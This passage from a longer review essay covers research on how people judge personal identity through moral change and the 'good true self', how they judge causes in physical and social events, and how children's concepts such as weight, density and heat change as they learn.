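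*Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept* proposes another explanation, that a change disrupts identity more when people think the changed feature causes many of a person's other features. Moral changes may be especially disruptive because moral traits seem to cause many other traits. Strohminger and Nichols's fifth experiment counts against a crude version of this idea, because attention and planning affect almost everything a person does, yet changes in them scored well below moral changes. It doesn't rule out the idea, since people may not think of attention as a cause of someone's other traits.

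### Families of people with dementia

To study real cases, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) used online support groups to recruit and survey 248 relatives and friends of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease is best known for memory loss, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement. About three quarters of respondents described a spouse or partner.

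They rated how far the patient was "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases impaired daily life to a similar degree. Strohminger and Nichols then combined this question with three others, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger, into a measure of perceived identity change. They estimated the effect of each symptom on this measure while holding the other symptoms constant. When moral change was one standard deviation greater, perceived identity change was 0.73 standard deviations greater. Loss of language had a smaller effect (0.15), and memory loss had no detectable effect (−0.03).

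However, among the 114 Alzheimer's patients, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, about half that for moral change (0.52). It was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but the group was too small to rule out a real effect. The "moral" category was also broad, and in the separate analysis of frontotemporal dementia it included apathy and loss of inhibition as well as antisocial behaviour and reduced empathy. According to The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium*, the philosopher William Hirstein thinks that what Gage lost was rational control. Families may likewise be reacting to a loss of self-control.

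Moral change was also associated with worse relationships, and perceived identity change statistically accounted for the entire association. Strohminger and Nichols infer that people withdraw from a patient who no longer seems to be the same person. They also tested the reverse order, in which a damaged relationship makes the patient seem different, and found weaker estimates. But everyone answered all the questions at once, so the survey cannot establish which came first. A hurt spouse may also remember the patient as kinder than he was.

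### Observers find the true self in changes they approve of

Participants in a study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) read about a person whose behavior had changed and judged whether the change reflected the person's true self. They were more likely to say it did when the change was morally good. In a second experiment, participants' answers also depended on their own moral values.

*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated both experiments with 803 Americans because the original samples were small (130 and 201 people). On a nine-point scale, participants rated the person as truer to themselves after a good change (6.8) than after a bad one (5.2) or a neutral one (5.7), such as switching from one kind of computer to another.

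The second experiment used changes that either liberals or conservatives tend to favour. The liberal changes included going from sexist to egalitarian and from denying global warming to supporting the environment. The conservative ones included going from atheist to religious and from promiscuous to monogamous. For each change, participants rated how far the person's true self had emerged.

| Observers | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
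|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Each group thought people became more truly themselves by moving towards the group's own values. The effect was far larger than in the original study.

The belief that the true self is good has limits. When participants had to attribute a change to the true self, to a "surface self" learned from others, or to neither, they chose the true self slightly more than half the time for bad changes and only about a third of the time for neutral ones. In a story about a boss, they chose the true self more often for the bad change than for the good one. People may therefore think that both good and bad moral traits lie deeper than neutral ones, such as a taste in computers, and also be more inclined to see the good ones as deep.

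### Getting better and getting worse

If people think the true self is good, they should see a man who becomes cruel as moving away from his true self, and a man who becomes kind as moving towards it. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) tested whether this affects whether people judge him to be the same person. Half of the 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel after an accident, and half read about a cruel Phineas who became kind.

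Tobia made clear that he was asking about numerical identity by describing a disagreement in which Art thinks that Phineas has changed but is still the same person, while Bart thinks that Phineas has died and someone else now exists. On a scale from 1 (full agreement with Art) to 7 (full agreement with Bart), the average rating was 2.6 when Phineas improved and 3.3 when he got worse. The two changes were nominally the same size, so size alone cannot explain the difference. But both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards thinking that even the cruel Phineas was the same person.

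Addiction is a more ordinary example. In *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019) told 235 Americans about a man who either became addicted to drugs or recovered. Participants rated how much he had changed at 74 out of 100 when he became addicted and 65 when he recovered, so people evidently see recovery as a big change too. Five further studies pointed to moral decline as the main reason he seemed different when he became addicted.

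The pill experiment fits the asymmetry less well. Removing psychopathy is an improvement, yet it scored 74, while removing empathy scored 64. The two changes may not be equally large. The question was also different, since participants rated how much a person would change, and becoming a better person is certainly a change.

### Identity or similarity?

In *Nothing Personal*, Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom (2018) argue that many experiments throughout the field fail to separate identity from similarity, and so don't support conclusions about what people think makes someone the same individual. In their example, Bob is generous and kind to animals at 20, but later robs shops and kicks dogs. He is very different, but he is still Bob, with the same birthday and passport, and he still owes his taxes.

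De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied with four arguments:

- If Bob starts out cruel and becomes kind, he changes just as much, but people say he is still the same person. In their own earlier analyses, judgements of similarity did not account for this difference, while belief in a good essence did.
- Gage's family meant what they said. They felt that the person they loved had gone.
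- Passports and taxes follow legal identity, which can stay the same when personal identity does not.
- People treat moral goodness as an essence, believing it to be inborn and stable, and a thing that loses its essence stops being what it was.

Starmans and Bloom replied in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* They accept that people believe in a good true self, and that this makes becoming good look like a smaller transformation. But they argue that a man's kindness can be the most important thing about him and he can still exist after losing it. They compare saying Gage was "no longer Gage" to saying "I'm just not myself today", which nobody means literally. They also think that legal identity partly follows people's intuitions about who is who. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body, we would give the patient a new legal identity, but we don't do that when someone becomes wicked. They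 allow that severe dementia may end a person while the body survives.

Starmans and Bloom have the stronger argument about numerical identity. Even Tobia's participants, who had the distinction explained to them, mostly sided with Art. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* makes the same point by noting that no one would tell the injured Gage he couldn't withdraw money from Phineas's account because he wasn't Phineas. Dual character concepts have two criteria, one concrete and one based on values. For example, a researcher who fakes data is a scientist by profession, but in another sense isn't a scientist. Gage could likewise be Phineas in one sense and not in another, just as people count a liquid as water in only one sense.

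Two preregistered studies in *One—But Not the Same* revisited Tobia's comparison and the one between losing memory and losing conscience. To try to remove the ambiguity, they used names and pronouns, as people do when they keep track of someone in conversation, instead of asking about "the same person" or setting up a philosophical debate. When asked this way, participants gave no sign that the moral differences affected their judgements of who was who.

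The earlier experiments may still have measured more than similarity, because similarity explains poorly why people give different answers about two changes of equal size. The belief in a good true self explains this well. When people say that the cruel Gage is "not the same person", they probably mean that he no longer expresses who he was, not that someone died. Urminsky and Bartels add that most people consider more than numerical identity when they think about a person over time. For example, a woman whose father has lost much of his mind knows he is the same man but is still troubled by how he has changed.

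### Children and other cultures

Children judge moral goodness to be more stable than intelligence and other traits, according to work that Strohminger and Nichols review. Heiphetz and colleagues (2018) found that 8- to 10-year-olds, like adults, thought people would change more if they changed a widely shared moral belief, such as that hitting is wrong, than if they changed a controversial one. But only the adults thought that going from a good belief to a bad one would change a person more than the reverse. This suggests that people treat shared morals as central to a person before they see getting worse as a bigger change than getting better. The children were also well past infancy, so these studies give no reason to count the true self as core knowledge.

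*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2018) found that even Americans with a low opinion of humanity tended to see the true self as good. People in Russia, Singapore and Colombia did too, and the effect was about as large as in the United States. The researchers chose these countries to test whether the belief depends on Western individualism, because their cultures put more weight on relationships and less on independence.

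Religious ideas suggest that a similar belief is older and more widespread. Strohminger (2018), in *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, compares the true self to the atman of Hinduism and Jainism, a person's moral centre, which passes from one life to the next. But a religious doctrine is weak evidence of how ordinary believers think, and four countries are a small sample. Researchers have not yet tested the belief as widely as they have tested the role of intention in moral judgement.

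Wong and Feldman replicated the moral-self effect in a further study. The effect also varies between individuals. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people with more psychopathic traits give moral information less extra weight, or none, when they judge identity.

### What depends on the true self

Tobia's second experiment concerned which of a person's wishes to honour. He adapted a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about a young Russian who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, the man signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Years later, he asks her to revoke it. Participants were more inclined to treat the older man as a different person, who could not release her from the promise, when he had lost his generous ideals (3.6) than in a version where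 he had gained them (2.9). But the question tied identity to the promise, so some participants may have sided with the peasants and chosen whichever answer about identity gave them the land.

Advance directives raise the same problem in medicine. A woman may ask doctors not to prolong her life if she develops dementia, and then seem content once she has it. If the illness has hidden her true self, the directive still expresses what she really wants, but if she has merely changed, doctors have more reason to go by her present contentment. People may also feel that the directive doesn't apply to the later patient, because she no longer seems to be the woman who wrote it. Tobia suggests that they may feel this because she has changed for the worse, rather than because she has changed so much.

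Blame normally requires numerical identity, since nobody should go to prison for another person's robbery. But beliefs about the true self also affect how people judge the person who did the act. Earlier studies had found that an observer's moral opinions affect whether they think someone is happy, is weak-willed, really values something or deserves praise or blame. In five experiments using those studies' materials, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, found that the belief that the true self is good helped to explain these effects. For instance, if a woman feels cheerful but an observer thinks her life is bad, he may doubt that she is really happy because he supposes that deep down she wants something better.

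Authenticity is the value that depends most directly on the true self. The philosopher Joshua Knobe discussed what being true to himself would mean for Mark Pierpont, a Christian who disapproved of his own homosexual desires. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, members of the public tend to say that his desires reveal who he is, while most philosophers identify a person with the values he endorses. Knobe thinks the public's answers depend on whether they see a gay life as valuable. The writer Noah Millman, quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), suggested that Pierpont would see the conflicted self as his real one, because the desires and the repression both came from him.

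### The circle

Suppose a liberal and a conservative both want to help Pierpont live as he truly wishes. The liberal thinks a gay life would be good for him, concludes that his desires are his true self, and encourages him to follow them. The conservative encourages him to resist them. Each claims to be deferring to Pierpont, but each has partly relied on their own values to decide what he wants, so neither can cite his true self as independent support for those values.

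How serious this is depends on what else goes into the judgement. As a rough model,

true-self judgement = a × evidence about the person + b × observer's approval.

Lee and Feldman's results show that b is above zero, but they don't measure a, because every observer read the same brief stories. If a is large, a person's history can still outweigh the observer's preferences. If a is close to zero, "honour his true self" means little more than "do what I approve of".

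One defence is that the observers are reasoning sensibly. If most people want to be good deep down, and a liberal is right about what is good, she should expect moves towards liberal values to come from a person's true self. Her inference would then be no worse than any other that relies on a prior. But a conservative can reason the same way from his own view of the good, so the judgement still depends on the observer's values. There is also reason to doubt that either of them learned this prior from observing people. A summary for the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club* notes that people also see many non-human things as essentially good, although those things have no hidden moral motives.

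An experimenter could estimate both numbers by varying the evidence and the observer's approval separately. Religious and atheist observers would read two stories. In one, a man joins a church after secretly wanting to since childhood. In the other, he joins soon after moving in with devout friends. If both groups judged that joining reflected his true self more in the first story, and by a similar amount, their judgements would be tracking something about him. If only the religious observers did, they would mainly be using his history to justify what they already favoured.

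This circularity doesn't affect numerical identity, because a liberal and a conservative will agree about which man Pierpont is. It affects judgments of similarity only where people disagree about how much moral traits should count. So a daughter making decisions for a father with dementia knows whose wishes she is trying to follow, and she can find out what he used to say and do. If that evidence is mixed, she could ask a relative who disagrees with her about religion or politics what his true self would want. If they agree, the answer is less likely to have come only from her own values.

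## Who or what caused an outcome

Two boys throw stones at a window and it breaks. A neighbour can see the stones fly and the glass fall, but she can't see one event cause the other. Causation is a latent variable, so she has to infer which stone, if either, broke the window. She may care about the answer even though the repair costs the same either way, because it affects which boy she thinks owes her a new pane.

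### Launching and unseen agents

Sometimes causation seems visible. In the 1940s, Albert Michotte showed people a black square that moved up to a red one and stopped, and the red square then moved off. *Michotte’s research on perceptual impressions of causality* describes people's clear impression that the black square pushes the red one, although both are only shapes in an animation. *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons* adds that a gap in time or space between the two movements removes the impression, and that newborns already pay more attention to such launches than to interrupted movements.

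Newborns might simply prefer continuous movement. Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble (1987) tested whether six-month-olds register which object acts on the other. Some infants watched a film of one object launching another, and others watched the same film with a short delay before the second object moved. When the infants lost interest, the experimenters played the film backwards. This reversed the direction of movement in both films, but it swapped the roles of pusher and pushed object only in the launch. Infants' interest revived more for the reversed launch, which suggests that they had registered those roles.

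*Secret Agents* (Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey, 2005) tested whether infants also infer a cause they have never seen. A hidden experimenter repeatedly threw a beanbag over a low wall onto a stage. After another throw, an arm reached onto the stage, either from the side the beanbag had come from or the opposite side. Infants who assumed somebody had thrown the beanbag should be more surprised by an arm from the opposite side. The table gives average looking times in seconds, including those from two control conditions.

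| Age | What flew over the wall | What then appeared | Same side | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Beanbag | Hand | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| 12 months | Beanbag | Toy train | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| 12 months | Furry puppet | Hand | 14.5 | 12.1 |
| 10 months | Beanbag | Hand | 8.4 | 10.5 |

The result with the train shows that infants had not just learned that everything comes from one side. They had seen the puppet jump about by itself, so it needed no thrower. However, the difference between the beanbag and the puppet was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, and infants may have relied on their long experience of watching hands move things. *Knowing Who Dunnit* (Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey, 2007) partly answers the second worry. In its experiments, 9.5-month-olds used the position of a hand or an unfamiliar puppet to predict movement, but not that of a toy train.

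Toddlers also look for missing causes. In *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, some two-year-olds saw a light come on with no visible cause. When an experimenter later pressed a button, 11 of 16 looked towards the light, as though the button might be the cause. Only 4 of 16 did so if the experimenter had seemed to cause the light earlier. Toddlers may recognise causes more easily when an agent could be involved. In *Mind the Gap*, they treated a moving block as the cause of a toy aeroplane's motion only when they had not seen the block start to move, which meant a hidden person could have pushed it.

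### Running events again without the cause

Adults often have to judge how far a particular thing caused an outcome. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, propose that they do this by imagining what would have happened without it. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. According to the model,

P(A caused the outcome) = P(the outcome would have been different | what happened, A removed).

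Nobody can be certain where B would have gone, so the model reruns the scene many times without A and adds small random changes to B's direction from the moment A would have hit it. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) gives an example in which B misses the gate in three runs out of four, so the probability that A caused it to go in is 75 per cent. The same method works for prevention. In one film from the 2021 experiments, A knocked B away from the gate. Without A, B went through in 572 of 1,000 runs, so the probability that A prevented it from going in is 57 per cent.

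In a preliminary study, 41 people said whether A had caused or prevented the outcome in 18 films, and another 41 said what would have happened without A. The two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96. But the films also differed in what actually happened, so people might have judged causes by the visible collisions alone.

Phillip Wolff's force dynamics model (2007) explains causal judgements by the directions of the forces involved. Suppose a fan blows a toy boat into a buoy. The fan "caused" the boat to hit the buoy if the boat was heading elsewhere, and "enabled" it to if the boat was already heading there. According to the model, people can make this judgement without imagining what would have happened without the fan.

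To test this alternative, Gerstenberg and his colleagues made pairs of films in which the balls moved and collided in exactly the same way, so the forces between them were the same. In one film of each pair, a brick would have blocked B even without A, and in the other the brick was out of the way. People judged the two films very differently. In an earlier version of the experiment, people gave A an average rating of 90 out of 100 for preventing B from going in when B would otherwise have gone in, and 9 when it would have missed anyway (Gerstenberg, 2019). For causing B to go in, the average ratings were 87 when B would otherwise have missed and 19 when it would have gone in anyway. A theory based only on the collision can't explain these differences.

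In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues looked for signs of the simulation itself. They tracked the eyes of 30 people, ten for each of three questions. Among people asked whether A caused or prevented the outcome, 23 per cent of rapid eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have taken without A. The figure was 22 per cent among those asked what would have happened without A, but only 6 per cent among those asked how close B came to the middle of the gate or how widely it missed.

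These eye movements came before the collision, so strictly speaking people were predicting B's path, not reconsidering something that had already happened. But they did this mainly when the question required a comparison with that path, and the model better fitted the judgements of people who did it more often. This is good evidence that adults consider the alternative outcome, but weaker evidence that they run several noisy simulations.

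Infants probably do something simpler. Gerstenberg's review reports that when an experiment requires real counterfactual reasoning, children don't reliably answer questions about what would have happened until they are six or seven. They may have the ability earlier, since the questions are hard to understand, but their early sense of who pushed what doesn't have to depend on it.

### Several causes at once

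Removing one ball is a poor test of what caused an outcome when there are several possible causes. Suppose one ball rolls into a stationary ball, which knocks a target ball through the gate. Without the stationary ball, the first ball would have knocked the target through itself, but people still think the stationary ball was partly responsible.

The 2021 model adds further tests. A ball is a "how" cause if a small change in its starting position would have changed exactly when or where the target went in. It is a "sufficient" cause if it would have made the difference with the other candidate gone. The researchers fitted the weights of these tests to 41 people's ratings of responsibility in 32 films:

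responsibility = 11.0 + D × (29.0 × whether + 25.3 × how + 32.0 × sufficient)

D is the probability that removing the ball would have changed anything about the outcome, even its timing. The last column of the table shows the results of this formula for five of the films.

| What happened | Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ball knocks another into the target | First ball | 1.00 | 1 | 0.67 | 87 |
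| | Middle ball | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 46 |
| Two balls hit the target, and both are necessary | Either | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | 66 |
| Two balls hit the target, and one would have been enough | Either | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 68 |
| One ball knocks an obstacle out of the target's way | Ball that clears the way | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| One ball hits the target just before another would have | Ball that hits it | 0.23 | 1 | 1.00 | 75 |
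| | Ball that arrives too late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Across all 32 films, the model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.61 with the "whether" test alone, 0.82 with "how" added and 0.87 with "sufficient" as well. A rival model based on ten visible cues, such as speed and contact, reached 0.77. The extra tests may explain why earlier experiments seemed to conflict. In 1982, Thomas Shultz concluded from studies of adults and children in different cultures that people look mainly for a plausible mechanism. But when Chang (2009) showed people a toy train knocking down a house of cards, their judgements depended on whether the cards would have fallen anyway, not on whether a person had pushed the train or only opened a gate for it. In the 2021 study, some people put most weight on "how" and others on "whether" and "sufficient".

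The model is less accurate when one ball reaches the target just before another. Nearly everyone rated the ball that hit the target close to 100 and the late one zero, while the formula gives 75 and 11. Gerstenberg regards such cases as an unsolved problem. They also matter outside the laboratory, since few people would excuse a thief because another thief was about to take the same bicycle.

### Things that did not happen

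People also name omissions as causes, as when flowers die because a gardener didn't water them. An omission transmits no force, and an observer can't remove it from the scene. *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission* extends the simulation model to these cases. To judge whether B went through the gate because A didn't hit it, the observer imagines A hitting B and works out whether B would still have gone through.

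This standard counts too many people as causes. The flowers would also have lived if a passing stranger had watered them, but people say the gardener killed them and don't mention the stranger. The simulation gives the same result for both, so something else must lead people to choose the gardener. The obvious difference is that watering the flowers was the gardener's job.

### Why the match and not the oxygen

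A match can start a forest fire only if there is oxygen in the air, but people say the match caused the fire. Choosing among the many things an outcome depends on is called causal selection. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) explains this choice by what people regard as normal. An event can be abnormal because it is unusual or because it breaks a rule, and both kinds of abnormality seem to affect the choice in similar ways.

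In one example, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Both usually take pens. If only assistants are allowed to take them, people tend to say the professor caused the problem. They are less inclined to say so if professors are allowed to take them too.

Icard and colleagues propose that people imagine an event happening or not happening in proportion to how normal each possibility seems. When they imagine it not happening, they check whether it was necessary. When they imagine it happening, they check whether it would have been sufficient even if other things had varied. For an event C,

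strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

Suppose that C and another event, A, both happened. If the outcome needed both of them, then C's necessity is 1, and its sufficiency is P(A), the chance that A would also happen. If either would have been enough, C's necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1. With P(A) at 0.5, the formula gives these strengths:

| | C is abnormal, P(C) = 0.1 | C is normal, P(C) = 0.9 |
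|---|---|---|
| Outcome needs both | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Either is enough | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The first row shows the familiar preference for abnormal causes. The second shows a new prediction that an abnormal event should seem less of a cause when either event alone would have been enough. Icard and colleagues tested this prediction in two studies, and people's judgements agreed with it.

The formula also explains why one event's normality affects judgements about another. In a study by Kominsky and colleagues (2015), Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number. The coin's strength is 0.99 if the dice have to total more than 2, which is nearly certain, but 0.51 if they have to total more than 11. People were indeed less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when the roll he needed was unlikely. When either heads or a good roll is enough to win, the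 coin's strength is 0.5 whatever the dice have to total, and the roll's likelihood made no difference to people's judgements.

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, suggest a different calculation, in which people imagine possibilities that are likely and similar to what happened, then pick the factor most strongly correlated with the outcome across them. If we ignore similarity, the correlations for the four cases in the table are 0.69 and 0.30 when the outcome needs both events, and 0.30 and 0.69 when either is enough. The order is the same as Icard's, so we can't use these cases to choose between the theories. The coin and dice game is more useful because, when either is enough to win, the coin's correlation with winning should be much higher if the dice roll is unlikely. Allowing for similarity would shrink this difference but not remove it,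 so the 2015 result fits Icard's formula better. Quillien and Lucas report that their theory does better across a wider set of old and new data.

### Are people answering a question about blame?

The professor broke a rule, so participants who say that he "caused the problem" may only mean that it was his fault. *Following the FAD* tested theories that use normality to define causation and found that their predictions failed in several variations of a simple scenario. The paper draws on a proposal by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) that everyday statements about causes are about responsibility. Samland and Waldmann (2016) similarly suggest that the effect comes from how people understand the question.

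Blame cannot explain every judgment about causes. Nobody is at fault when a coin lands heads, yet the dice affect how people judge it. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe (2009) described a machine that short-circuits when two wires touch its battery at the same time, and people said the cause was the wire that wasn't supposed to be there. A defender of the responsibility view could say that people hold wires responsible in some looser sense, but that would make the view harder to distinguish from its rival.

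Cases where either event alone is enough to produce the outcome raise a stronger objection. If people only wanted to blame the rule-breaker, they should call that person more of a cause in these cases too, but they call that person less of one. On the other hand, when Roxborough and Cumby (2009) changed the story so that professors usually took pens and assistants usually didn't, but only assistants were allowed to, people still tended to pick the professor as the cause. Rules therefore seem to matter more than frequency, at least in that story. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, point out that experiments on unusual actions tend to neglect what the people in the story know, which could affect judgements of both cause and blame.

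### When it matters who did it

Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron (1991) tested whether people care how an outcome came about, using a story about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. In one version, he recommends a salad dressing that he knows will make his opponent ill. In the other, he says nothing when his opponent chooses it. His intention and the result are the same in both versions, but participants often judged the harmful action worse than the harmful omission. These participants tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes. In the second version, the opponent would have chosen the dressing even if the player had been absent, so the simulation model's test of removing the candidate cause supports their distinction.

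This difference in moral judgement is not universal. Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser (2010) found that rural Tseltal-speaking Maya in Mexico did not judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions in moral dilemmas, although a more educated and less rural Maya group did. In follow-up questions, the rural participants still gave actions a larger causal role. They apparently drew the same causal distinction as people elsewhere but gave it less moral weight, much as Yasawans seem to represent intentions without always relying on them. Few communities have taken part in such studies, so it isn't clear how common this is.

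People also value causing things themselves. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that produces any result in the world that its user would have produced, and thought it would be disturbing to let it live our lives for us. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. To earn the most money, given their own estimates of who would be right, participants should have bet on themselves 56 per cent of the time, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to stay in control. This suggests that they valued depending on their own answer, although some may have been more confident in themselves than they reported.

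Causes are harder to assign in groups. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020) let people choose between receiving money and saving a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse, and others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if anyone took the money. People were more likely to take the money in groups. If someone else in the group takes the money, refusing it saves no mice, so a member who expects that may see no point in refusing. But someone who cares about not being a killer still has a reason to refuse. Many people either gave that reason little weight or cared more about the money.

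When people judge others, they consider both the difference an agent made and what the agent intended. Gerstenberg describes films in which one character moves a block out of another's way. Viewers thought the helper was much less responsible for the other's success when a gap in a wall would have let the other through anyway, even though the characters moved identically in both cases. They gave even less credit to a character who seemed to be trying to get in the way.

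Cultures differ in whether they look for causes in a person or in the situation. Joan Miller (1984) found that American adults explained people's behaviour more often by their dispositions, while Hindu adults in India referred more to the context. The difference was small among eight-year-olds and grew with age, so people probably learn which causes to look for. Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng (1994) found a similar contrast between American and Chinese students for social events but not for physical ones. In a further study, they asked Chinese and American respondents whether recent murders might have been averted if the killer's circumstances had been different. Both groups could consider such alternatives, but they disagreed about which ones would have changed the outcome.

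### Is the cause partly a matter of values?

If norms affect which cause people pick, people with different values may disagree about causes even when they agree about what happened. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) found that people who disagreed about whether abortion and euthanasia were wrong also gave opposing causal judgements about those who performed them.

Some philosophers treat norms as part of causation itself. Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) gives a formal account in which judgements of causation depend partly on what is normal. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward replies that picking out one cause is only one kind of causal judgement, so norms can influence it without making causal claims in general less objective.

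Woodward's distinction fits the experiments well. People with opposite views about the pens can agree that the receptionist would still have had a pen if either the professor or the assistant had not taken one. The rules don't change that fact, but they affect whether people call the professor or the assistant the cause.

The distinction matters when someone wants not to have caused something. Suppose a woman asks her brother to drive over, and a lorry driver who has run a red light hits his car. She may feel better when she learns about the red light. Icard's formula can explain this, because the driver's offence makes her request seem less of a cause. But her brother would still have been safe if she hadn't asked. The red light is therefore irrelevant if she wants her request to have made no difference, but if she wants not to be the one who caused the crash, whether she has what she wants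 depends partly on how drivers ought to behave.

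## What happens to these variables when people learn better theories

A young child may say that the sun is alive and a tree is not. By the age of eight or nine, she will probably say the opposite. If she wanted to protect living things all along, her wish may have changed, or she may only have learned what it covered. Which is right depends partly on what kind of learning took place.

### Facts, beliefs and concepts

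Some learning only adds facts. A child who knows what crickets, ears and legs are can understand at once that crickets have ears on their legs. Other learning revises a belief, as when she finds out that the insect she took for a cricket is a grasshopper. In both cases she keeps the concepts she had. In conceptual change, the concepts themselves change, so she can think things she could not have thought before. Telling a child that gold is the element with atomic number 79 does not change her concepts in this way, because she has no concept of an element or an atomic number.

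*Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) describes several forms of conceptual change. One concept may split into two, two may merge into one, or people may change their minds about which of a thing's features are essential. Usually several concepts change together. The old and new sets of concepts can then be incommensurable, meaning nobody can state the beliefs of one in the terms of the other.

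Children's idea of life changes in all these ways, according to *Specifying the domain-general resources that contribute to conceptual construction* (Tardiff, Bascandziev and colleagues, 2020). At first, children take "alive" to mean much the same as "active" or "real", and they think of animals as beings that act on purpose. Between the ages of about five and twelve, they build a theory in which air, food and water must enter the body and move through it to keep it alive. They separate being alive from being active, and merge plants and animals into a single category of living things.

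Tardiff and colleagues tested 83 five- and six-year-olds who were just starting to build this theory. Children who were better at switching between rules and holding back a response had made more progress, even allowing for how many facts and words they knew. Working memory and fluid intelligence made no detectable difference. Self-control seems to do more than help children express what they already know. In an earlier training study, it predicted how much children improved their theory of life, but not how many separate facts about animals they learned. If it only helped with expression, it should have helped with the facts too.

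Research on adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, also suggests that knowing facts is not enough to learn a better theory. These adults know many words and facts for their general level of intelligence, but they do no better than six-year-olds when researchers interview them about what is alive.

### How a child separates weight from density

Carey's best-developed example is about matter. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, gave 78 children aged three to nine tasks about size, weight and density. The youngest thought of weight as how heavy a thing feels and had no concept of density. Children of five to seven had one concept that covered both "heavy" and "heavy for its size", and children of eight or nine had a separate concept for each.

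An adult can say that a log is heavier than a lead fishing weight but that lead is heavier for its size. A child with a single concept for weight and density, which Carey calls "degree of heaviness", cannot keep these claims apart. The child also insists that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, which makes sense if weight is what she can feel. She can't find a rule for what floats, because the log floats and the lighter lead weight sinks.

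A teacher can't solve this by telling her that

density = weight / volume.

A child who is taught the formula relating weight, density and volume will take "weight" to mean degree of heaviness, and "density" will mean nothing to her. Most children at this stage have no concept of volume either. Carey proposes that the formula can still serve as a placeholder, a set of symbols whose relations to one another the child learns before she knows what they stand for. She then gives the symbols meaning by using analogies, thought experiments and models. Carey calls this process bootstrapping, and illustrates it with a curriculum designed by Carol Smith.

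Smith's students first consider a grain of rice, which they say weighs 0 grams. But they can see that 50 grains weigh something, which would be impossible if each grain weighed nothing. They then use a very sensitive balance to weigh a fingerprint. This encourages them to think of every bit of matter as having weight, even bits too light to feel.

Next, the students work with drawings of boxes that contain evenly spread dots. The number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density. A steel block might be 4 boxes with 12 dots in total, or 3 dots per box. Half the block is 2 boxes with 6 dots, which is still 3 per box. Cutting the block halves its weight but doesn't change its density, so weight and density can't be the same quantity. When the students draw liquids in the same way, they can find the rule they had missed, that a solid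 object floats if it has fewer dots per box than the liquid.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor once argued that all concepts expressed by single words are innate. One reason to think so is that a learner can't test a hypothesis about density without already being able to think about density. Carey's answer is that learners can acquire new concepts by bootstrapping. The child has to work out the adult concept of weight along with density, so she isn't merely combining concepts she already had (weight, volume and division), as a sceptic might claim. Carey adds that children's answers are consistent across many tasks, which would be surprising if they were only confused about a word.

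A change like this can leave an old wish unclear. Suppose a boy wants the "heaviest" ball to anchor his toy boat, and later learns that the big wooden ball weighs more but only the small lead one sinks. Neither "greatest weight" nor "greatest density" is exactly what he meant. Since he wants an anchor, he should take the lead ball, but if he had wanted the heaviest ball for its own sake, nothing would settle which one he wanted.

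### Heat and temperature

Scientists once had the same difficulty with heat. In Florence in the 1650s and 1660s, the experimenters of the Accademia del Cimento used a concept, translated by Carey as "degree of heat", that did not distinguish heat from temperature. A century later, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black did experiments that required the distinction. *April 23, 1762* (Williams, 2012) describes one of the facts involved, that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer. By modern measurements, melting a kilogram of ice takes about as much heat as warming a kilogram of water from 0 to 80 °C. Black also recognised that equal weights of different substances, such as water and mercury, need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree, as *After chemistry and electricity, heat* recounts.

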